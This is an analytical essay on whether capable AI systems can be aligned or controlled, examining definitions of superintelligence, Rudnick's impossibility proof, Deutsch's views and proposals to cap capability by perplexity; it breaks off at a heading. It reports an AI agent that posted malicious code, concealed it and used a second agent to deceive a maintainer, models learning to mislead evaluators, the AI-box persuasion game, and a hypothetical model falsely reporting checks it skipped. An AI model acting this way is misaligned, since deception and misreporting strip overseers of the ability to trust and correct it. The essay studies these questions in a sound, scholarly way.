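# Whether AI Systems Can Be Controlled or Perfectly Aligned Once They Form Their Own Preferences

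## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI safety try to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm in two main ways. Alignment is the attempt to make a system pursue what people want it to pursue. Control is the attempt to keep the ability to limit, correct or stop a system whatever it pursues. A common argument holds that both must fail once AI becomes capable enough, because a system that thinks for itself will sooner or later want something its makers did not choose. People usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it has four steps:

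1. A sufficiently capable AI system forms its own ideas.
2. Some of these ideas are preferences that differ from what the system's makers intended.
3. Such a system, if it is more capable than the people overseeing it, can defeat their oversight.
4. So people can neither control the system nor align it perfectly.

Some of the people who built today's AI treat this as an urgent practical matter. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, hosted the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant AI systems that pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth,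 with nobody able to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). These figures are one well-informed person's judgments and aren't based on a calculation that others could check.

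Hinton's own remarks come close to steps 2 and 3. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he told the audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, and that he compared people supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. The comparison leaves out that people make the system they supervise. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who see this as people's one key advantage, because designers decide the system's goals. How much that advantage helps depends on how developers give a system its goals.

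### How a language model gets its behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the program should do. The behaviour of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead comes from a very large collection of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers arrive at those numbers.

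In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. This happens over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, whether it is a sermon or a scam email.

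Post-training then narrows this down. Developers may train the model further on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which gives outputs a positive or negative score and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop, the scores come from people's ratings. For mathematics or programming, they can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

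Developers write code to compute the score and change the weights, but no one writes code that specifies the model's goal. Developers may also write long documents on how the model should behave, but these reach the model only as more text, in training or in use. The way the finished model tends to behave results from all the adjustments together, and developers learn about it largely by testing.

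The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways the result can differ from what developers intended. Sometimes the score is a poor measure of the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. In other cases the score is fine, but the system still learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

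The coin experiment is good evidence that unintended dispositions arise in training. It also shows that step 2 hardly needs step 1, because this agent had nothing you would call ideas. It is much weaker evidence that such dispositions *must* arise or persist. An obvious remedy is to move the coin around during training, and the same report lists more varied training environments among the promising lines of research.

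### Preferences and goals

In this report, a preference is a stable disposition to choose one outcome or task over another. The term doesn't imply feeling or consciousness. A model that picks whichever of two tasks is listed first has no preference between them, because its choice changes with the order.

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. An incident that Christiano described in Toronto shows why this distinction matters. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude was given a challenge. To complete it, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A human who maintained the code stood in the way. The agent tried to hide what it had done, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary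 user and argued that the request was reasonable.

The system worked against the people who could stop it, much as in step 3, but its final goal came from the testers, and it deceived the maintainer as a means to that goal. One can fairly reply that a readiness to lie for a task is a disposition nobody intended, and so an instance of step 2. Either way, a system can resist people without inventing a final goal of its own.

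### Alignment, control and oversight

Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and a stated target. The target must be stated because there are several possible ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A chatbot that helps a user get around its developer's rules is aligned with the user's intentions but not the developer's.

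Yampolskiy quotes a formal definition by a researcher named Worley that makes the idea more exact. Take a set of choices *X*, and let *U*<sub>H</sub> and *U*<sub>A</sub> be functions that give the value of each choice to a human and to an AI. The AI is aligned with the human over *X* if, for every pair *x* and *y* in *X*,

*U*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>H</sub>(*y*) implies *U*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≤ *U*<sub>A</sub>(*y*).

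In words, whenever the human ranks *y* at least as high as *x*, so does the AI. This definition is a little too broad, because an AI indifferent between all options would satisfy it. The useful part of the definition is the phrase "over *X*". The coin-collecting agent ranked its options as its trainers did on all the levels it had trained on, but not on other levels. Perfect alignment means alignment guaranteed in every situation the system could meet, so *X* has to include situations nobody has tested or thought of.

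In practice, people use "alignment" more loosely, as a matter of degree. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Observed behaviour, however good, could not establish that a model is *perfectly* aligned.

Control is people's ability to limit, correct or stop a system whether or not it agrees. Much of it concerns the system's surroundings, such as whether it can reach the internet, which accounts it can open and whether it can spend money. Oversight means judging a system's conduct and acting on that judgment, and people may do this themselves or through tools they trust. Control depends heavily on oversight, because an off switch is of little use if people cannot tell when to press it.

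Not everyone uses "control" this narrowly, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Yampolskiy divides it into capability control, such as confinement and shut-off mechanisms, and motivational control, which means designing a system so that it does not want to do harm. In the terms used here, motivational control is alignment. He illustrates the range with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

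- Under explicit control the car halts at once, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them.

On the narrower definition, any of these cars is under control if it would stop when the passenger insisted. The car heading for the rest stop may have inferred the passenger's wishes perfectly and still be impossible to overrule.

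### Why control and alignment can come apart

A bookkeeper can be aligned with the owner of a small firm and still be, for practical purposes, outside his control. After twenty years there, she holds the passwords, and nobody else understands the accounts. If she decided to empty them, the owner would find out too late to stop her. She never does, because she is honest and cares about the firm. A guarded prisoner is controlled but not aligned. He would leave tonight if he could, but the walls and guards keep him in.

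Both arrangements can work, but the owner relies on having judged the bookkeeper's character correctly, while the prison relies on its walls, whatever the prisoner may want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between a system's capabilities and its propensity to use them, and notes that capabilities relevant to loss of control do not by themselves cause it.

Step 4 therefore makes two claims, and each needs its own support. Step 3 bears only on the claim about control. If a system can get past any guard, guarding it will not work, but this does not establish whether the system would want to get past one. Even for control, step 3 is incomplete, because a system that can defeat the people who judge its conduct may still be unable to get out of an environment with no network connection and few permissions.

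The alignment half of the claim rests on step 2. A system with a preference its makers did not intend is, by definition, not perfectly aligned with their intentions, so the open question is whether every sufficiently capable system must end up with such a preference. Even if it must, that may matter less than it seems to. If a system turns out to prefer translating poetry to filling in spreadsheets, and nobody planned that, it is not perfectly aligned, but no one is in danger. The danger comes when a system wants something its overseers oppose and also has the access to act on it.

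The word "can" in step 4's "neither … nor" claim is also ambiguous. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and noticed that people use "impossible" in two senses. It may mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms, or it may mean "I can't see any way to do that." The second sense describes the current state of research, which can change.

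### Who holds what

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can at best make it safer, never completely safe. The physicist Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, thinks it is wrong even to try to fix the goals of a truly general AI, because it would be a person and morally entitled to rebel. Yudkowsky and his institute hold that the problem is solvable in principle but that nobody is close to solving it. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), he said that aligning superintelligence is beyond current human institutions. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sketches how developers might train AI to have motivations that stay safe even when it could successfully go rogue, though he grants that his sketch is not yet a solution. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than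 even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the answer themselves, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

It helps to know which premise each side would reject. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) developed a method for this in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to reconstruct guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorted every premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. In 76% of cases, the argument needed at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196.

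About two thirds of the basic disagreements about existential risk were over causal beliefs and forecasts. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Definitions matter to the four-step argument, although they accounted for only about 4% of the basic disagreements on existential risk. Steps 2 and 3 are mostly causal claims and forecasts, which evidence can support or undermine. But the definition of "perfectly" in step 4 can settle the alignment half before anyone looks at evidence, and the definition of "sufficiently capable" can do the same for step 1. If a system only counts as sufficiently capable once it forms its own ideas, step 1 is true by definition, and we can't use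 it to predict whether the systems developers are now building will ever meet that description.

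## What counts as superintelligence, and what follows from each definition

People who say that a "sufficiently capable" AI would form its own preferences usually mean artificial superintelligence (ASI), a term with several definitions. Some definitions concern only what a system can do. Others require a will of its own or a particular kind of computing power, which can make part of the four-step argument true by definition.

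### Definitions by ability

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, 2019). This definition is very demanding because the machine has to outperform the best person at every intellectual activity.

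The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that does far better than the most capable people "in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among the fields, as well as creativity in science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't qualify because it was good at only one thing. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they don't qualify either. Bostrom thinks they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and you can't hold a conversation with the scientific community. It isn't obvious whether a thousand AI agents working on one project would count as one intellect under this definition.

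Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a looser definition, which Rudnick adopts. It requires an ASI to greatly outperform "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", rather than in "practically every" domain. A system could meet this definition by far outperforming everyone in mathematics, strategy and psychology, even if it were very bad at writing jokes. The word "current" ties the comparison to people as they are now, so the threshold would stay the same even if later generations became much more capable.

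The same book separates thinking faster from thinking better. Rudnick illustrates speed with an ordinary adult whose mind runs 10,000 times faster than normal. If her chess opponent takes two minutes over a move, she has about two weeks to think about hers. If someone needs one second to press her off switch, she has nearly three hours to consider what to do. Better thinking is a difference in quality, like the one between a person and an ant. Extra time would never let an ant play chess, and some tasks may be as far beyond people as chess is beyond ants.

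These definitions don't specify what the system wants. The sped-up woman has preferences of her own, but she had them before anyone sped her up, though she might well change some of them with 10,000 years of thinking in every calendar year. In 2003, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could plausibly have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. He thought it just as possible that one would want only to make paperclips and would resist any attempt to change that. He expected a general superintelligence to show initiative and make its own plans, but a plan can serve a goal that someone else supplied.

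A small part of step 1 does follow from the 2003 definition. If scientific creativity is one of the fields, then a superintelligence must produce new scientific ideas. But the argument requires new ideas about what to pursue, and a new idea about how a protein folds isn't one of those.

Bostrom's reassurance depends on his assumption that designers would specify a superintelligence's original motivations. That assumption fits hand-written software better than language models, whose dispositions come from training. His definition therefore leaves open whether a superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend, and developers can't settle this just by deciding what goals they want it to have.

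### Definitions that add something to ability

Some people won't call a machine truly intelligent until it can choose its own objectives. David Deutsch, for example, describes a truly general AI as a person who may reject what its makers want. Step 1 is true by definition if we use the word this way, but the definition covers fewer systems. A system that proves theorems, runs laboratories and out-negotiates every diplomat would fall outside it if the system pursued only objectives that people gave it. We couldn't use the definition to draw conclusions about such a system, which could still be dangerous.

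Other writers think that nothing could ever meet such a definition. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) summarises Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument that machines cannot have a will. In their view, every AI application rests on human intentions, even one that produces random outputs. They conclude that AI will never become uncontrollable, but that doesn't follow even if they are right about the will. The agent that posted malicious code on GitHub was pursuing a goal its testers had set, and it still deceived the person who could have stopped it.

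A second kind of addition comes from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Some proofs that nobody can contain a superintelligence start by assuming that it can run every such program, on input that may be as complex as the state of the world. Universality alone is an undemanding requirement. An old laptop meets it, apart from its limited memory, but has no preferences and does not resist being switched off. The proofs depend on the words "every program", and they concern what anyone can guarantee in advance rather than what a system would want.

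### Rudnick's proof

Rudnick makes the boldest claim about definitions. He argues that an ASI is uncontrollable in the strict logical sense, so that there is no possible world in which people control one. His argument has ten steps, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. A true ASI is essentially more intelligent than every human.
2. Let *x* be a true ASI.
3. Anyone who solves the control problem can in some way limit what *x* can do.
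4. So if humans solve it, at least one human can limit *x*.
5. Anyone who limits what *x* can do is at least as intelligent as *x*.
6. Suppose humans have solved the control problem. By 4, some human has limited *x*.
7. By 5, that human is at least as intelligent as *x*.
8. By 1, *x* is then not a true ASI.
9. This contradicts 2.
10. So the supposition is false, and necessarily so.

The core argument needs only premises 1 and 5. Premise 1 implies that every human is less intelligent than *x*. Premise 5 implies that anything that limits *x* is at least as intelligent as *x*. Therefore, no human limits *x*.

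Rudnick uses "essentially" to mean that an ASI is more intelligent than all humans in every possible world, as Socrates is human in every possible world. This confuses what the definition of an ASI requires with what must be true of a particular machine. Every bachelor is unmarried by definition, but any particular bachelor could marry. Similarly, a machine must outperform people to count as an ASI, but a particular machine that does so could stop, for instance if someone removed most of its processors. The mistake doesn't invalidate the proof, but correcting it shows one way people might limit an ASI, which is to reduce its intelligence until it no longer counts as one.

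The conclusion follows from the premises. Rudnick says we can check the argument without investigating the world because it relies on definitions. But premise 5 isn't part of any definition of ASI. Good and Bostrom both define ASI by how well the system performs, not by who can limit it, so premise 5 needs separate support. Rudnick is also arguing for logical impossibility, so one coherent case of a less intelligent agent limiting an ASI is enough to refute the claim. For example, a superintelligence could run on a computer with no network connection and an hour of battery life, and a technician could decide not to plug in the charger.

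### Hard cases for premise 5

Rudnick raises most of the difficult cases himself. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has practically no intelligence, yet it controls ants, which have a little. It infects an ant, makes it bite into a leaf high up in a tree, then grows out of its body and infects more ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it seems to move the ant without changing what the ant wants.

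Rudnick answers that premise 5 covers only superintelligences, so the ant is not a counterexample. That is correct, but the restriction makes the premise much less appealing. Premise 5 sounds plausible because it looks like one case of a general rule that a less intelligent party can't limit a more intelligent one, and the fungus is a counterexample to that rule. Rudnick then has to explain why superintelligences should be an exception, and he admits that the true answer is unknown. He suggests that there may be a threshold of intelligence above which only equal intelligence can impose limits, much as consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power.

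Rudnick has better support from an experiment. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked by text with a gatekeeper, who would receive $10 for not letting him out. He did this twice, and both gatekeepers let him out. Yudkowsky hasn't explained how he persuaded them. Rudnick reasons that if a person can do this, a superintelligence might too. The experiment is a fair warning about relying on a guard's willpower, but two role-plays with $10 at stake are weak evidence for a universal law. They also didn't test a box that the gatekeeper can't open.

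Rudnick's other main argument is an analogy with chess. Nobody can beat AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go, in a fair game. You might win by cheating, and his examples are taking days over each move while AlphaZero gets minutes, or getting help from a more powerful computer. He then compares controlling AI to a game played across the whole world, where the only unbreakable rules are the laws of physics. Since neither side can break those, he says, the more intelligent side wins.

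But neither of his two cheats breaks a law of physics. By his own account of the rules, the people overseeing an ASI may run it slowly, pause it while they think, or use other machines against it. Some of those machines can be simple, because a short program can check certain kinds of work that it could never have produced. The starting position also matters. A decent amateur with a king and queen will beat AlphaZero if it has only its king. Developers choose a system's starting position when they decide on its network access, permissions and hardware. It is fair to worry that they won't choose one that favors the overseers, since an agent with internet access and a budget is far more useful than one without, but that depends on what developers do and can't be settled by logic.

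Rudnick thinks two further objections are stronger. In the first, developers give a system a goal while it is only about as intelligent as a person. The system keeps that goal as it improves itself to superintelligence, because any change to the goal looks bad by the goal's own standard. If that happens, people have limited something more intelligent than they are.

The second objection is that an ASI might consent. Suppose someone copies a human mind onto very fast hardware and asks it not to harm people. It might ignore the request, as we would ignore one from an ant, but it is logically possible for it to agree. Rudnick grants that one such case would make premise 5 false.

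### Whether "significant" control saves the proof

Rudnick replies that in both cases people have only *insignificant* control. To be significant, a limit must not be one that would exist anyway. The speed of light, for example, limits every machine on Earth, but that does not solve the control problem. The limit must also last as long as the ASI does. Rudnick then adds the word "significantly" to premises 3 and 5.

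He argues that the two objections fail with that change. The instilled goal lasts only as long as the system wants to keep it. Gandhi would have refused to press a magic button that made him willing to kill, but a brain injury might have changed his moral judgment. Similarly, a cosmic ray could flip a bit in a machine's memory. The system can also withdraw its consent at any time.

Rudnick is right that neither case is control in the sense used here, because both limits hold only while the system agrees to them. A superintelligence that goes along with our wishes is like the bookkeeper who could empty the accounts but never does. An instilled goal, if it lasts, is alignment. Rudnick could therefore exclude both cases without the word "significantly", but his proof would then have no bearing on alignment. He nearly concedes this when he allows that someone might create a friendly AI using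 insignificant limits.

The reply doesn't rescue premise 5. Suppose people run an ASI for one minute on a sealed computer, it fails to get out, and they destroy the computer. They made the seal, and it lasted as long as the system did. Both of Rudnick's conditions hold, and a less intelligent party has imposed the limit. The scenario contains no contradiction, even if the experiment would be reckless or would probably go wrong.

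To rule it out, Rudnick would have to demand more than a limit that lasts, and his wording does shift that way. He first requires that a significant limit persist, then that we *know* it will persist, and finally he objects that nothing guarantees it. But nobody can guarantee that cosmic rays won't disrupt a lift or a pacemaker, so by that standard people control no machines at all. The standard also makes intelligence irrelevant, since a stray particle can flip a bit however clever the engineers are. Rudnick says that a "super-superintelligence" could control an ordinary ASI, but it couldn't meet this standard either.

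So the reply changes the meaning of control from an ability people have to a permanent guarantee. Haider does something similar openly in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defining "complete control" as full predictability plus total adherence to safety requirements, and arguing that it is unattainable. Complete control in this sense may be unattainable, but pilots control aircraft in weather that nobody can fully predict. Yampolskiy's pessimistic case is easier to test. He thinks some types of control may be possible in certain situations, but that partial control is probably not enough in most cases. How much control is enough depends on the system and its surroundings, and evidence can help settle the question.

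Accepting Rudnick's proof would also have the odd result that any system people managed to limit would, for that reason, not be an ASI. A laboratory could build a machine that outperforms every living scientist and keep it confined for fifty years, and the machine would not count as a superintelligence. People who worried about ASI would still worry about that machine.

Rudnick also cites two writers who reach similar conclusions less formally. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that nobody could punish an AI for breaking a contract, because it could keep copies of its mind in many places. The historian George Dyson proposed a law that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Both arguments add a premise that isn't in the definition of ASI. Dennett's assumes the system has enough access to copy itself onto computers its owners don't run. Dyson's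 law, if true, rules out understanding such a system, but riders controlled horses for thousands of years without understanding how a horse's brain works.

### Attempts to measure the gap

In Premises 1 and 5, intelligence is a single quantity that places people and machines on one scale. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed something like this scale for practical reasons. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

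They suggested perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", as a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He sees most modern AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text.

Perplexity measures how good those predictions are. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Testers take text that the model hasn't seen and note the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

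loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>.

If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

According to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal source code. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.2. Over the same period, the models gained fluent conversation, then expert-level skill in cybersecurity, and most recently results on open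 mathematical problems. Because a small drop in loss accompanied a very large gain in ability, it is hard to predict what the next small drop would bring.

This yardstick doesn't fit the proposal, because Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, and no perplexity score obviously corresponds to human ability. We don't identify the best human minds by how well they guess the next token of a company's source code. The proposal also doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies respect it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, since OpenAI does say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. For questions of control, this condition seems more useful than the score.

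Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one metric among several. He also quotes a staff member at METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, who isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right metric but finds it better than counting computing power alone, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

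Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete scheme would need to make up for them. He pointed out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models partly learn to solve science problems and write code. A company at its limit could leave pre-training unchanged and put its effort into reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss could then differ greatly in what they can do, including how well they could outmaneuver people.

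An alternative is to test finished models on many tasks and combine the results, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does with a large set of benchmarks. This captures the effects of later training, but the tests have to keep up with the models. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

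A deeper problem with a combined score is that AI abilities are very uneven. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described systems that outperform people at some tasks, and since then models have solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. The same models can misread a simple picture that a child would get right. Unless either humans or AI systems are better at everything, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability is given, and there is no correct set of weights. "More intelligent than all humans" therefore has no single threshold. Good's definition avoids this difficulty by requiring superiority in every ability, while Bostrom's two definitions leave readers to decide how much "practically every" and "many" cover.

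A system's overall score matters less for control than a few abilities, such as deceiving people, breaking into computers and noticing when someone is watching. A system could have these abilities well before it met anyone's definition of ASI, while another might meet the 2014 definition and be poor at all of them.

### What each definition settles

If a definition concerns only ability, step 1 is an empirical claim and needs evidence. Defining superintelligence does not oblige anyone to build it. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

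| An ASI is a system that… | Do preferences of its own follow? | Does uncontrollability follow? | Need anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities (Good, 1965) | No. The definition covers performance only. | No. It takes a further premise, such as premise 5. | No. One lasting human advantage would be enough to miss the mark. |
| vastly outperforms the best people in practically every field (2003) | No. New scientific ideas follow, but new final goals don't. | No, though great social skill would help it to persuade its guards. | No. |
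| greatly outperforms people across many general domains (2014) | No. | No. Much depends on which domains, and on its access. | No, but developers could cross so vague a line without noticing. |
| thinks much faster than people | No. A sped-up mind starts with the preferences it had. | No, but people have less time to react. | No. Developers can also run a fast system slowly. |
| thinks better than people in kind | No. | No, but people may not foresee its methods. | No. |
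| chooses its own objectives | Yes, by definition. | No. It may lack the means to pursue them. | No. A very capable system without this power is a different thing. |
| can run every possible program | No. A laptop comes close to meeting this. | Not from universality alone. | Nobody can build the ideal version, which needs unlimited memory. |
| no less intelligent agent can limit | No. | Yes, by definition. | No. Any system that people can limit is a different thing. |

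## What makes a preference a system's own

Whether a very capable AI would have preferences of its own depends partly on what "its own" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways. They may mean that the system has the preference, that nobody intended it, that the system endorses it on reflection, or that the system chose it by its own standards. People can easily shift between these meanings within an argument. For example, someone might observe that training gave a model a quirk nobody planned, then conclude that the model has made up its own mind and wants to be free.

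### One preference in four senses

Suppose a company gives a language model 4,000 customer records to check one at a time. The model reads the first 200, writes a short program that guesses the results for the rest, and reports that it checked them all. It does much the same with contracts and test results, and when it can choose between jobs, it picks the less repetitive one.

A model has its own preference for avoiding dull work if its tendency to avoid such work is stable. If it does so only because a user asked it to play a lazy clerk, the preference isn't its own, because the behavior stops when the role-play ends. This sense of "own" doesn't depend on where the preference came from.

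Whether anyone intended the preference depends on its history. Perhaps raters skimmed long answers during training and scored a quick summary as highly as a full check, so training rewarded shortcuts nobody wanted. Or perhaps the company was paying for computing time and deliberately trained the model to avoid long, dull jobs. In principle, both histories could produce identical weights, so you can't tell whether the preference was intended by studying the model alone. You also need to know what its developers were trying to do, and they may have wanted only part of what they got, such as the speed but not the false reports.

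The standard account of *endorsement*, Frankfurt's (1971) *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, is about people. It calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have such a desire a second-order desire. Someone has a second-order *volition* if they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take it.

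Frankfurt then compares three addicts, each of whom will take the drug whatever he thinks about it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires should win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The record-checking model could resemble any of them. Like the unwilling addict, it might keep writing itself reminders to read every record and skip them anyway. Like the wanton addict, it might plan its shortcuts cleverly without ever considering whether to be a system that takes shortcuts. It would endorse the preference only if it resembled the willing addict, for example by asking to keep the habit if developers gave it a say in its next round of training.

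Frankfurt's "wanton" doesn't care which of his desires move him, but he can still reason well about how to satisfy them. Similarly, a highly intelligent system could have many preferences and endorse none of them. A person can also endorse a desire that someone else caused. Frankfurt imagines a willing addict, who endorses his desire for the drug even though someone deliberately addicted him. He thinks the addict and the person who addicted him may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. A model could likewise endorse a preference that its developers deliberately gave it.

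One might object that if training can produce a taste for shortcuts, it can also produce approval of that taste, so it is unclear why the approval should count as more the model's own. Frankfurt allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and without good reasons. He thinks a person who commits to a desire without reservation has no further question to settle about it. This explains how reflection can end, but the commitment may still have outside causes. Frankfurt accepts that, since he means his account to work whether or not everything we want has a prior cause.

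Finally, the model might have *chosen* the preference by its own standards. Suppose it starts with no preference between reading every record and skipping some. It studies thousands of past jobs and finds that nearly all errors occur in a few types of record. It concludes that it would catch more errors by concentrating on those, and from then on it prefers to skip the others. If the figures had been different, it would have preferred to read everything. Unlike an endorsed preference, which may exist long before the system approves of it, a chosen preference exists because of the system's reasons.

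### People do not choose their first preferences

In that last case, the model hadn't chosen the standard it judged by, which was that catching errors is worth the effort. People are in the same position. A child doesn't choose to like sweet things or to find long division dull. Later she may become an accountant, although the work is repetitive, because she values security, and she may value security because her parents were often short of money. She can question whether security should matter to her, but only by relying on something else she cares about. Nobody can choose their first standards, because they would have nothing to choose them by.

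No human would have a chosen preference if the standards behind it also had to be chosen, and the standards behind those, without end. A more useful requirement is that the system judges by its current standards and can revise any of them in light of the others. The fact that a preference came from training is therefore a poor reason to deny that it is the system's own, just as an accountant's love of security is still hers if she got it from her parents. Developers do have more influence over a model's first preferences than parents have over a child's, because they can adjust the model's connections after every answer, but they often fail to get the preferences they want.

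### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch argues that any general intelligence would choose its own objectives. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses.
2. Nobody knows in advance which ideas a new explanation will need, so the whole space of ideas must be open to such a mind.
3. "Objectives are ideas like any others", and the mind creates and improves them as part of the same search.
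4. A general intelligence therefore revises its objectives, using methods and criteria that are also its own.
5. So nobody can prove from its initial state what it will never think, short of running it.

The account of explanation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and Deutsch applies it even to imitation. If you watch someone cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling to put in it, you have to guess what they are trying to achieve before you can copy them usefully.

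Deutsch contrasts general intelligence with chess programs, which he says have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 only by confining their attention more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A general intelligence could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose instead to play the most interesting move, invent a new game, or refuse to play. Deutsch therefore sees creating such a mind as more like raising a child than like ordinary programming. He thinks that making one that cannot help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be mentally unable to choose his own path in life. A mind treated like that would be "morally entitled to rebel", and he expects that some eventually would.

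David Deutsch does not think this applies to current AI. In a 2022 interview, TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI*, he compared the moral behaviour of AI systems to that of a trained dog, which follows rules without making moral judgments. In a September 2025 interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he said that he writes perhaps twice as fast with the help of language models, but that they are "nothing like" a general intelligence and are heading in almost the opposite direction. He expects the first sign of general intelligence to be a theory of what it is, rather than an impressive machine.

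David Deutsch has also accepted a test that a machine could pass. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes human thinking as "primarily about choosing motivations". When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solves quantum gravity and can explain why it picked that problem and how it solved it, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence. So anyone who uses his argument to predict that a larger ChatGPT will form its own objectives needs a further reason to think it would be the kind of mind he means.

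### Which objectives have to change

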